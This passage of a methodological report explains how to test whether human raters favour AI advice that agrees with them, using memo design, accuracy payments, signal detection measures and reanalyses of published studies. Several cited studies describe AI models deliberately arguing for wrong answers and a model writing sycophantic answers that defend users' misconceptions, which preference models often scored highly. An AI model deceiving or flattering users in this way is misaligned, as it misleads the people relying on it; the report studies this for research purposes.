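Raters who have just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly. Evans and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for having the same people rate believability and validity in one session, and used a separate group of 32 people to check which conclusions were believable. A test of agreement bias can't use a separate group because it needs the raters' own beliefs, but the researcher can ask about those a week earlier, among many other questions. Some raters will change their minds during that week, but asking after they have read the memo would be worse, because the memo may have changed their beliefs.

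### Writing and assigning the memos

If the memo for yes cites five studies and the memo for no cites two, a rater who prefers the first may just be counting citations. Stated confidence matters too, because "almost certainly" will persuade some people more than "on balance". The simplest remedy is to give one writer, human or AI, the same template for both sides, such as 400 words, three sources and a stated probability of 80%. People who aren't taking the test can then compare the memos for tone with the conclusions blacked out. Writing several versions of each memo also helps keep the result from depending on one unusually persuasive phrase.

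The researcher should match the two memos only on features that have nothing to do with the truth, and let each side use the best real evidence available at the time. The correct answer often has better evidence behind it, and a careful reader can notice that. If the researcher strengthens the wrong memo and weakens the correct one until they are equally convincing, raters will have only their prior beliefs to go on, and it will be sensible to rely on them.

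Evans and colleagues assigned their passages with a Latin square, in which each student sees every combination of logic and belief once and each passage appears equally often in every combination. This isn't possible with policy memos, because a memo can't be classed as congenial or uncongenial until the rater has answered the question. Instead, software can divide the raters into believers and sceptics on each question and give each memo to a random half of each group.

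### One memo or two

The researcher could show raters both memos and ask which is better, as developers do when they collect ratings for RLHF. Since raters have to pick one, it doesn't matter whether they are generally generous or suspicious. This helps because general suspicion is common. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 194,438 participants across 67 articles and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. If raters judge each memo separately, a suspicious rater will reject many correct uncongenial memos, and will look biased unless the researcher also checks how many correct congenial memos they reject.

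Asking officials to choose between two memos gives less information per question than asking them to rate single memos. Choices can reveal bias only on conflict items, where the official's own answer is wrong. An official who is right on 28 of 40 questions provides only 12 of these, while ratings use all 40 questions.

Seeing both memos might also change how people judge, since each may draw attention to the other's weak points, but there is little evidence for this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Those who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers concluded that the arguments gave no overall advantage. The format should match the decision the researcher cares about, so an official who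 usually receives one memo should rate one memo.

Offering more than two answers causes another problem. Evans and colleagues pointed out that in an earlier experiment with five options, the logical answer was supposed to conflict with what people believed but was also true, so participants who chose it hadn't overcome their beliefs.

### What to ask the rater

The main question for raters should be how likely a memo's conclusion is to be true, because the gold label covers only the conclusion. Asking how good the memo is would be a poor test, because a memo with the wrong conclusion may still be clearer and more useful than its rival, so a rater who prefers it isn't necessarily mistaken. Asking whether the argument is sound has a similar problem, since a bad argument can lead to a correct conclusion.

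The wording of the rating question can change the result. The survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* separately measured how credible people found advice on a morally sensitive subject, whether they would take it, and whether it seemed politically biased. The source of the advice affected its perceived credibility and people's willingness to take it, but had no detectable effect on whether it seemed biased.

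How people use advice may also differ from what they say about it. To measure use, the researcher can ask raters for their own answer before and after they read the memo. The answer should be a probability, because a rater who already agrees with a congenial memo can't move towards it on a yes-or-no question. Someone who goes from 70% to 85% has used the advice. A rater who starts at 98% still has hardly any room to move, so the researcher should analyse such cases separately.

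### Paying raters to be accurate

Some raters may recognise the correct advice but give inaccurate ratings to support their own side. If so, paying them for correct answers should reduce the bias.

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023). Participants judged 16 political headlines, eight true and eight false. In an earlier survey, Democrats had found half of the true headlines and half of the false ones more believable than Republicans had, and the reverse held for the rest.

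In the first experiment, participants judged eight congenial and eight uncongenial headlines. Unpaid participants accepted an average of 1.91 more congenial headlines than uncongenial ones. Among participants who could earn up to a dollar for correct answers, the gap was 1.31, or 31% smaller. Nearly all of the change came from true uncongenial headlines, which paid participants accepted 52% of the time, compared with 38% for unpaid participants. The two groups were about equally likely to believe false congenial headlines, so an experiment that used only false headlines would have missed the effect.

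Payment evidently had an effect that prior knowledge alone can't explain, but it's less clear what changed. Across the four experiments, paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, so some may have thought harder rather than become more honest. Others may have guessed what the fact-checkers had decided. In the second experiment, the researchers paid some participants to say first whether their own party would like each headline. These participants judged accuracy worse than people paid for accuracy alone, even when they could earn money for accuracy too. A test of raters should therefore not ask whether colleagues would approve of a memo before asking whether it's right.

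Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, obtained a different result with much larger payments. Their 3,206 participants rated the truth of ten non-political headlines, such as one about a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet, on a seven-point scale. They then saw a Democrat's or a Republican's rating and could revise their own. The adviser's rating always equalled the fact-checkers' average, so following it was the best choice. When the payment was at most a cent, Democrats moved about 69% less towards a Republican's rating than towards the same rating from another Democrat. Republicans showed no reliable difference. Raising the maximum payment to $10 did not reduce the Democrats' bias.

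Democrats also said that people in their own party were better at the task, but they were mistaken, since both parties' initial ratings missed the truth by an average of 2.05 points. A $10 reward for a correct answer didn't change their belief either. This suggests that the belief was sincere, although Zhang and Rand acknowledge that $10 may have been too little to overcome a strong dislike of the other party.

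The two studies measured different things, so their findings can both be right. Rathje and colleagues varied whether the claim suited the participant's party, while Zhang and Rand varied only who gave the advice. All of Zhang and Rand's advice was correct, so they couldn't tell whether Democrats would also follow wrong advice from other Democrats.

Other results are just as mixed. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation* describes a 2015 study in which paying 17 cents per correct answer cut the partisan gap in answers about the economy by more than half. But PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports an experiment in which payment reduced the gap only slightly. Familiarity may explain some of the difference. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation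 is resistant to accuracy incentives*, argue that people unsure about an unfamiliar claim form a sincere belief that suits their side, and that payment can't then remove it. Policy memos contain many claims that are new to the reader, so payment may not help much with them.

Sincere and insincere raters are equally biased under the definition used here, but they need different remedies. Payment or closer supervision may help with insincere raters, while sincere raters need information, which some evidence suggests people accept. When Zhang and Rand told participants that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, participants raised their estimate of the chance that it was better overall by about 19 percentage points. A researcher can look for both kinds of bias by paying a random half of the raters for correct answers. The unpaid half gives the better estimate of bias in ordinary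 work, where officials aren't paid this way.

### What raters think of the AI adviser

A rater's general opinion of the AI adviser affects how much difference agreement should make. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of their answer and assumes the adviser's errors are independent of their own. If they think the adviser is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives congenial advice a 90% chance of being right and uncongenial advice a 63% chance. If they think it is right 60% of the time, the figures are 78% and 39%. The rater should therefore accept uncongenial advice in the first case and reject it in the second, and neither choice shows bias. To separate such differences from bias, the researcher needs to ask each rater beforehand how many of 100 similar questions the adviser would get right.

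In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues told 106 people that another OpenAI model, GPT-4, usually but not always answered correctly. The participants gave a probability before seeing each answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had assumed it was right. The questions covered surgery, law and the invented language Lojban, so most participants probably had no strong opinions about them. If a memo on a political subject had the same effect, a researcher who ignored trust in AI could easily mistake the effect for a preference for congenial advice.

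Raters should all receive the same accurate description of the adviser. In the experiment, GPT-4 chose its own answers and got 75% of them right, so the description was accurate, but only 12 of the 48 questions came with wrong advice. Assigning the AI a side at random would make half the advice wrong and give more useful data, but telling raters that the AI is usually right would then mislead them into accepting too much of its advice.

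Raters who learn the answers during the test will revise their opinion of the adviser as they go, so researchers should reveal the answers only at the end.

### Tests that raters know about

People may judge more carefully when they expect someone to check their work. In Rathje and colleagues' fourth experiment, one group received no payment but read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false news damages a person's reputation. The researchers also promised to tell them their score at the end. This group accepted 44% of true uncongenial headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among people who were paid. Their overall partisan bias didn't change significantly. Because the group received both the promise and the message about reputation, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from expecting a score.

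A researcher could tell a random half of the raters that some questions have known answers and not tell the rest. The difference in bias between the groups would show how far a formal test understates the bias in everyday ratings.

Another option is to mix test items into ordinary work. A company whose raters compare 200 pairs of chatbot answers a week could add ten pairs with gold labels. The added pairs must look like the rest. Asking for a rater's belief just before each one would reveal which pairs are tests, so the company would have to collect beliefs in an earlier survey. It could tell all its raters that it checks some of their work, but not which items.

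Ten items per person are enough to measure the average bias of a large group, but not to identify the biased individuals. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) measured belief bias in 157 students with four pairs of syllogisms. The effect was large on average, but students who showed it on one pair were no more likely to show it on the others. Judging individual raters requires a separate, much longer test.

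The same procedure works for questions whose answers aren't known yet. The researcher can assign the yes and no memos at random and sort the ratings into the four cells when the answer arrives. The cells may turn out uneven, and raters have to wait for any payment that depends on accuracy, though delayed payment can apparently still work. In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) surveyed Americans about future inflation around the 2024 presidential election and found that paying for accuracy reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' expectations by about 70%.

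## Calculating the bias from the ratings

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is a good worked example because the researchers recorded each judge's answer to a COVID-19 claim before an AI argued for a randomly chosen side. Of the 68 American judges, half had mainstream scientific views and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

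A judge first said whether a claim was true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then argued over three rounds for the answer the researchers had assigned it. It was instructed to put winning above honesty. The judge could ask it questions but couldn't open its sources, and then answered again after the last round. Rahman and colleagues call this format consultancy, and their judges completed 448 sessions of about 11 minutes each. The AI argued for the correct answer in 218 of them, or 49%.

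The calculations below are this report's own and use only the percentages and session counts in Rahman and colleagues' published results. A judge counts as accepting the advice if their final answer matches the AI's, and advice counts as congenial if the AI argued for the judge's first answer.

| Advice | Sessions | Judge's first answer | Judge accepted the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial and correct | 135 | Right | 89.6% |
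| Congenial and wrong | 90 | Wrong | 81.1% |
| Uncongenial and correct | 83 | Wrong | 74.7% |
| Uncongenial and wrong | 140 | Right | 50.7% |

Sorting the sessions by judges' first answers, rather than by their general views about COVID-19, matters because those views are a poor guide to which side of a particular claim a judge would agree with. Mainstream judges got 37% of the claims wrong at first, and sceptics got 41% wrong.

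### The congeniality gap

The *congeniality gap* is how much more often raters accept congenial advice than uncongenial advice of equal correctness. It was 14.9 percentage points for correct advice (89.6 − 74.7) and 30.4 for wrong advice (81.1 − 50.7), an average of 22.7. The effect of correctness is how much more often raters accepted correct advice than wrong advice. It was 8.5 points for congenial advice (89.6 − 81.1) and 24.0 for uncongenial advice (74.7 − 50.7), an average of 16.3.

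Averaging the two gaps removes the effect of congenial advice being correct more often. Judges accepted 86.2% of all congenial advice and 59.6% of all uncongenial advice, but that difference of 26.6 points overstates the bias because it includes this effect.

The middle rows of the table contain the conflict items. The judges had all started with the wrong answer on these items, and whether the AI agreed with them or corrected them was random. They accepted wrong advice that agreed with them 6.4 percentage points more often than correct advice that contradicted them. The standard error of that difference is √(0.811 × 0.189/90 + 0.747 × 0.253/83), or about 6.3 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even this standard error is probably too small, because it treats the sessions as independent although each judge took part in six or seven on average.

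Judges who had started with the right answer accepted congenial correct advice 38.9 points more often than uncongenial wrong advice. This difference combines the effects of congeniality and correctness. On conflict items, where the congenial advice was wrong, the two effects oppose each other and the difference is only 6.4 points. Half the sum of 38.9 and 6.4 gives the average congeniality gap, and half their difference gives the average effect of correctness.

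The congeniality gap was about the same for mainstream judges (21.9 points) and sceptics (24.6 points), so a researcher who looked only at this gap would miss that correctness seemed to matter less to mainstream judges. Correctness raised acceptance by 8.7 points among mainstream judges and 24.4 points among sceptics. When the AI agreed with them, mainstream judges accepted 91.2% of its correct advice and 90.7% of its wrong advice.

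### Truth sensitivity and readiness to accept

Percentages can mislead when raters accept nearly everything. Judges accepted 81% of the congenial wrong advice, so they could have accepted congenial correct advice at most 19 points more often, however well they told the two apart. Signal detection theory deals with this by estimating separately how well a rater tells correct advice from wrong advice and how readily they accept advice in general.

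In this theory, each piece of advice makes a stronger or weaker impression on the rater, who accepts it if the impression exceeds some threshold. Correct advice makes a stronger impression on average, but some incorrect advice makes a stronger impression than some correct advice. The simplest version assumes that the strength of the impressions follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct advice and one for incorrect advice.

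Let *H* be the share of correct advice that raters accept and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Truth sensitivity is the distance between the two curves:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

A rater who can't tell correct advice from wrong advice has a *d*′ of 0. The threshold, which measures response bias, is:

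*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

A negative *c* means that the rater accepts advice readily, and a positive *c* means that they tend to reject it.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial advice | 89.6% | 81.1% | 0.38 | −1.07 |
| Uncongenial advice | 74.7% | 50.7% | 0.65 | −0.34 |

For congenial advice, for example, *z*(*H*) is 1.26 and *z*(*F*) is 0.88. The difference is 0.38, and half the sum is 1.07.

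Agreement clearly lowered the threshold. The two values of *c* differ by 0.73, with a standard error of about 0.14. The two values of *d*′ differ by 0.27, with a standard error of 0.28, so there is no good evidence that judges were worse at spotting errors in advice they agreed with. The percentages had suggested they were, because correctness made a difference of 8.5 points for congenial advice and 24.0 points for uncongenial advice. Much of that gap arises because a rate of 81% has little room to rise. Trippas and colleagues found a similar pattern in the syllogism experiments.

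*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to ten datasets in which people received AI advice on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Rahman and colleagues' judges were somewhat better at telling good uncongenial advice from bad, but they changed their minds much more readily, perhaps because they faced three rounds of argument instead of a bare prediction.

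Calculating *d*′ for one rater often fails. A rater who sees six pieces of correct advice they already agree with may well accept all six, and *z*(100%) is infinite. Researchers sometimes replace 100% with an arbitrary figure slightly below it, but fitting one model to all the raters at once avoids the problem.

### Allowing for differences between raters and questions

Some raters accept almost any advice, and some questions happen to come with unusually persuasive memos. A regression model can allow for both. The usual choice is a logistic model, which works with log odds. If raters accept 80% of memos, the odds of acceptance are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. For rater *i* and question *j*, the model is:

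log odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁ × Congenial + β₂ × Correct + β₃ × Congenial × Correct + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ

Congenial and Correct are each 1 or 0. *u*ᵢ is high for raters who accept a lot of advice, and *v*ⱼ is high for questions on which most raters accept it. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions, which avoids estimating each rater's and each question's value separately from a handful of sessions.

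If *u* and *v* are left out, the other terms can be calculated from the four percentages. β₁ is 1.43, so agreement multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 4.2. β₂ is 1.05, so correctness multiplied the odds of accepting uncongenial advice by about 2.9. β₃, which adjusts for any difference in the effect of correctness between congenial and uncongenial advice, is −0.35 with a standard error of 0.49, so it could easily be zero. Estimating *u* and *v* requires the individual sessions, which Rahman and colleagues have published.

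A closely related model gives *d*′ and *c* directly. It replaces the log odds with *z* and codes correct advice as ½ and wrong advice as −½:

*z*(probability of acceptance) = −*c* + *d*′ × Correct

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022), Sultan, Tump and colleagues fitted such a model to 760 Americans' judgements of true and false headlines, with separate effects for each person and each headline. A factor that changes the constant term changes response bias, and one that changes the coefficient on correctness changes truth sensitivity. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a 2024 meta-analysis, uses the same approach to combine data from many experiments.

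A researcher should let agreement affect both *d*′ and *c*, because otherwise the model will attribute its whole effect to one of them. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (Perez Santangelo and Solovey, 2023) did this with 1,353 Argentines' judgements of 30 statements by politicians, and also let *d*′ and *c* vary between people and between statements. A test of agreement bias should also let the effect of agreement vary between raters, since some may have a large bias and others none.

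### Why a gap is not yet a bias

A rater who always knew the right answer would have no congeniality gap. But fallible raters should have one if their first answers are right more often than not, because agreement is then a sign that the advice is correct.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, congenial advice was right in 135 of 225 sessions, or 60%, and uncongenial advice in 83 of 223, or 37%. Judges would have been right 61.4% of the time if they had kept their first answers, compared with 60.0% for their final answers. Keeping every first answer means accepting all congenial advice and rejecting all uncongenial advice, so the slightly more accurate policy would have produced a congeniality gap of 100 points, the largest possible.

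*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with two rational decision-makers. The first always follows either the human or the AI, whichever is right more often. The second also uses everything that the details of each case reveal about who is right. People who score below the first would have done better with a fixed rule. Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 60.0%, just below the first decision-maker's 61.4%.

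Guo and colleagues also split the distance from the second decision-maker into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Rahman and colleagues' judges had both problems. They followed the AI in 133 of 223 disagreements, although it was right in only 83 of the 223, and it was wrong in 71 of the 133 cases where they followed it.

Signal detection theory can also give a rough idea of how large the gap should have been. If a share *p* of some kind of advice is right, a rater is right most often with a threshold of:

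*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′

For congenial advice, *p* is 0.60 and *d*′ is 0.38, so the best threshold is about −1.07, almost exactly the one the judges used. For uncongenial advice, *p* is 0.37 and *d*′ is 0.65, so the best threshold is 0.81, far stricter than the judges' −0.34. With the best thresholds, the judges would have accepted 31% of uncongenial correct advice and 13% of uncongenial wrong advice. Their congeniality gap would have been 63 points instead of 22.7, and their accuracy would have risen to about 64%.

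By this measure, the judges trusted uncongenial advice too much. The estimate is rough because the formula divides by *d*′, and each *d*′ has a standard error of about 0.2. It also assumes that the judges knew how reliable the AI was. If they thought the AI was right three times out of four, they should have given uncongenial advice a 65% chance of being right, and accepting most of it would have been sensible. Either way, the congeniality gap of 22.7 points is not evidence that they favoured their own side.

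### When judges heard both sides

Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 sessions in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after these debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for mainstream judges, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates and fell from 63.4% to 56.0% after consultancy. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% after debates and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy, and the difference between the formats was not statistically significant.

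The published percentages also show that debate's advantage came from judges who started with the right answer. These judges abandoned it 15% of the time after a debate, compared with 31% after consultancy. Judges who started with a wrong answer ended with the right one 45% of the time after a debate and 46% after consultancy, so debate was no better at correcting errors.

As a result, the more accurate format had the larger congeniality gap. After a debate, judges chose the correct side 84.8% of the time when it was congenial and 44.8% when it was uncongenial, a gap of 40.0 points. They had learned more from the arguments and had also held on to more of their correct beliefs. Using the gap as a measure of bias would therefore wrongly suggest that debate had nearly doubled the bias.

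Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Before the AI spoke, their Brier scores averaged about 0.27 in both formats. The average fell to 0.231 after debate but rose to 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving a confidence of 50% every time.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair to consultancy. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the original 68 judges for the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges had also already practised on the consultancy sessions. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than the whole group's, but people chosen for their reasoning might well handle arguments better.

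Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates. By default, it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges. When the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of individual human judges, and shared these with the debaters, it was right 78.5% of the time.

### The track-record benchmark

A researcher can compare raters with the track-record benchmark by fitting two regressions to the same memos. The first uses features the rater could observe to predict whether a memo was correct. These include whether the memo matched the rater's first answer, how confident the rater was in that answer and how many sources the memo cited. The second uses the same features to predict the rating. The weight on agreement in the first regression is the benchmark. If the weight on agreement in the second is larger, the raters show agreement bias.

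Karvetski and colleagues compare two regressions in this way to see which features of forecasters' explanations raters overvalue. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model compares how people use signs with how well those signs predict the truth. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, for instance, applies the model to nurses, comparing how much weight they give each piece of clinical information with how well it predicts a patient's actual risk.

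For Rahman and colleagues' judges, congenial advice was right 22.8 points more often than uncongenial advice, and the judges accepted it 26.6 points more often. With agreement as the only feature, the excess is 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so it could be chance. The right figure to use here is 26.6, rather than the average gap of 22.7, because raters don't know which advice is correct and the benchmark doesn't take correctness into account either.

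The answer depends on the scale. In log odds, the two weights are 0.93 and 1.44, which looks more like agreement bias, although the difference is a little under two standard errors. The calculation with the best thresholds suggested the opposite. The methods disagree because a yes or no doesn't show how much credit a judge gave the advice. A judge who thinks all congenial advice has a 60% chance of being right, and all uncongenial advice a 37% chance, has the weights right. But if that judge always picks the likelier answer, they will accept every piece of congenial advice and no uncongenial advice.

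Ratings given as probabilities avoid this problem. Suppose officials gave congenial memos an 80% chance of being right on average and uncongenial memos 45%, and that 60% of the congenial memos and 37% of the uncongenial ones proved right. The officials rated congenial memos 35 points higher, but those memos were right only 23 points more often, so the bias is 12 points. The officials also trusted both kinds of memo too much, by 20 and 8 points respectively, but general trust in the adviser is a separate problem with a different remedy.

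The other features matter because agreement may correlate with something else raters can see. If an AI adviser cites more sources when it agrees with the official, the official may be responding to the sources. Including the number of sources in both regressions separates their effect from that of agreement. The regressions should leave out anything raters couldn't have known, such as later events.

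The benchmark should also be set separately for each rater. When a computer picks the memos at random, an expert who gets 80% of the questions right should, on average, rate memos they agree with 60 points higher (80 − 20) than memos they disagree with, while a colleague who gets half of them right should rate both kinds the same. If the researcher used the average benchmark of 30 points for both raters, the expert would look biased for being well informed, and the colleague could overrate agreement by 30 points without anyone noticing.

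A few dozen questions give only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy, so it's better to use the first regression to predict accuracy from things like experience, past scores and stated confidence. If confident raters turn out to be no more accurate than hesitant ones, the regression will give confidence no weight and will show which raters rely on it.

### When the rater was right to begin with

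When a question has only two possible answers, raters who receive congenial correct advice or uncongenial wrong advice must have started with the right answer, and those who receive congenial wrong advice or uncongenial correct advice must have started with the wrong one. So if correctness seems to matter more for uncongenial advice than for congenial advice, the reason may be that raters respond differently to questions they already get right.

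An invented example shows how this can happen. A hundred raters answer an easy question, which 80 get right at first, and a hard one, which only 30 get right. For each rater, a computer picks a memo for one side at random. The raters ignore whether a memo is correct or agrees with their first answer, but they know less about the hard question, so they accept 80% of memos on it and 60% on the easy one.

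| Advice | Memos on the easy question | Memos on the hard question | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial and correct | 40 | 15 | 65% |
| Congenial and wrong | 10 | 35 | 76% |
| Uncongenial and correct | 10 | 35 | 76% |
| Uncongenial and wrong | 40 | 15 | 65% |

These raters didn't respond to errors or to agreement, yet they seem to prefer wrong advice when they agree with it and correct advice when they don't. A researcher might wrongly conclude that agreement stops people from noticing errors. The average congeniality gap is zero, as it should be, because the ratings of advice they agree with and advice they disagree with each include one cell of raters who started right and one of raters who started wrong.

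In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges accepted advice 70% of the time when they had started right and 78% when they had started wrong, averaged across the two cells in each case. This restates the finding that correctness mattered more for uncongenial advice, and we can't tell from the percentages which description is better. The difference between the two values of *d*′ has the same weakness. The average gap and the comparison on conflict items are safer measures.

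The question term *v* in the logistic model would solve the problem in the invented example, because the raters' readiness to accept advice there depended only on the question. It doesn't solve it if people who know the answer to a question also treat advice about it differently from people who don't. No model can then separate the effect of starting with the right answer from the interaction, β₃.

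### Keeping an answer out of inertia

A rater who accepts congenial advice also keeps their first answer, and some raters may keep it without giving the advice any weight. An official who skims every memo and repeats their first answer will have a congeniality gap of 100 points, but that gap doesn't measure how the official judges arguments.

Rahman and colleagues' judges changed their answers in 164 of 448 sessions, so most of them weren't simply repeating their first answers. Even when the AI agreed with their first answer, they changed it in 14% of sessions. Berger and colleagues' data contain much stronger signs of inertia. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was correct, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, but a second person who answered the same question without seeing the advice got it right 71% of the time. The first person may have had a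 sincere reason for the mistake, such as a misleading detail in a photograph, so this doesn't prove inertia.

The simplest check is a control group that answers each question twice without reading a memo. Suppose 85% of this group give the same answer both times. If 90% of raters keep their answer after a memo they agree with and 50% after one they disagree with, the first memo has raised the share who keep their answer by 5 points and the second has lowered it by 35. The memos raters disagreed with therefore changed far more answers, although the raw gap of 40 points would suggest that raters had relied mainly on the memos they agreed with.

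Recording probabilities before and after the memo makes the comparison more precise, but equally strong evidence doesn't move a probability by equal amounts in both directions. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of an answer, and each side's memo should double the odds in favour of its conclusion. The congenial memo should raise the rater's confidence to 82%, and the uncongenial one should lower it to 54%, which are changes of 12 and 16 points. The changes are equal in log odds, so the researcher should use log odds to check whether uncongenial memos move raters less than congenial ones. This check measures only how raters respond to the memo, so it won't detect a rater whose initial 70% was too high.

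### How many raters and questions

If the benchmark is known exactly, an 80% chance of detecting a congeniality gap 5 points above it requires a standard error of at most 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. This takes about 2,150 independent ratings if the four cells are equal in size and raters accept advice about as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges did. That is nearly five times the number of consultancy sessions, 448. Detecting a gap 10 points above the benchmark would take about 540 ratings.

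Ratings by the same person aren't independent. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. In *Something's different* (2025), a study of how accurately people detect errors and differences, that share was 19%, and another 17% came from differences between the test items. With 6.6 sessions per judge, a ρ of 0.19 would double the variance and make standard errors 44% larger.

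The correction applies fully to comparisons between different people. Mainstream judges' final answers after consultancy were 8.3 points less accurate than sceptics'. The standard error of this difference is 4.6 points if the sessions are treated as independent and 6.6 points after the correction. Rahman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference using their own model, which allowed for repeated judges.

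The congeniality gap compares the same people's responses to two kinds of advice, so a rater's tendency to accept nearly everything raises both rates and mostly cancels out. The remaining variation between raters is in the bias itself. If the true gap has a standard deviation of 15 points between raters, and each rates 40 memos, detecting an excess of 5 points takes about 125 raters. If the gap were the same for everyone, 54 would be enough. Even with 400 memos per rater, 76 raters would be needed, because testing a few people at length doesn't show how typical they are.

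A shortage of questions is harder to notice. The benchmark depends on how often raters' first answers are right, and if every rater answers the same 40 questions, recruiting more raters won't show how people would do on other questions. Suppose the share of raters who start with the right answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 40 questions, the standard error of the average share is 20/√40, or 3.2 points. Under random assignment, the benchmark is the share of first answers that are right minus the share that are wrong, so its standard error is twice as large, at 6.3 points. That is more than the 5-point bias the researcher hoped to detect. With 400 questions, the benchmark's standard error falls to 2 points. The researcher can give different raters different subsets, so nobody has to answer all 400.

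For designs too complicated for such formulas, the researcher can simulate the experiment. Perez Santangelo and Solovey generated artificial data containing effects of the size they expected, fitted their model to it and increased the number of participants until the data favoured each effect over no effect by at least ten to one. They settled on 1,200 participants. A simulation can also include raters whose bias varies, questions of unequal difficulty and a few wrong gold labels.

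Identifying which individuals are biased is possible, but it takes more data than measuring the average, as Berthet's four pairs of syllogisms showed. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) calculates each participant's truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and "myside bias", the extra readiness to accept claims that suit one's own side. On a scale where 1 means no measurement error, the reliability of these scores was 0.68 for truth sensitivity, 0.91 for the threshold and 0.75 for myside bias. Such scores can show which kinds of people tend to be more biased. But a quarter of the variation in the myside bias scores is due to measurement error, so a ministry shouldn't use them to decide which official may review memos.

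## What such tests have found in human raters

Few studies of human raters use questions with known answers and also record what each rater believed before reading the advice. People often cite studies that lack one or the other as evidence that raters reward agreement.

### AI answers that side with the user

The best-known of these tests is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for comment. A language model wrote a sycophantic answer defending the misconception and a helpful truthful answer explaining why it was wrong. The researchers also wrote three plain truthful answers, such as "That seems wrong to me."

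The first rater was a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic used to train its 2023 chatbot, Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer above the plain truthful one for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the helpful truthful answer highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, even for models of that period. The 95% comes from comparing a full paragraph with a single sentence, so the model may have scored the paragraph higher only because it was more detailed. The sycophantic paragraphs also had an advantage over the helpful truthful ones, because for each misconception the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They did this to see how raters cope with very persuasive falsehoods, but it means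 that the two kinds of answer differed in polish as well as in truth.

The 45% is about 15 of 33 misconceptions. The "hardest" misconceptions are those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so any true claims mislabelled as misconceptions would also tend to fall in this group. One of the researchers had checked the AI-written misconceptions with web searches and GPT-4, but the paper warns that some may still be true. The hardest group includes the claim that processed food has made human diets worse than they used to be, which many nutritionists would defend. If five of the 33 labels were wrong, and the model favoured the supposedly sycophantic answer on all five, its true error rate would be 10 in 28, or 36%.

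Sharma and colleagues then showed crowd-workers the sycophantic answers alongside the helpful truthful ones and asked which was better in each pair. The workers weren't allowed to look anything up. Five of them judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

These workers were judging replies to another user, and the sycophantic answer matched that user's belief. Nobody recorded what the workers themselves believed. A worker who chose the paragraph in favour of brown sugar may have already agreed with it, but may also have found the argument convincing or liked the writing. The experiment therefore measures truth sensitivity (whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from a correction) and can't show agreement bias.

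The experiment also has no items on which the user is right, so a rater who distrusted every answer that sided with the user would have scored 100%. To make it test for agreement bias, a researcher would need to ask each worker beforehand whether the claim was true, and to add correct claims that sound like misconceptions.

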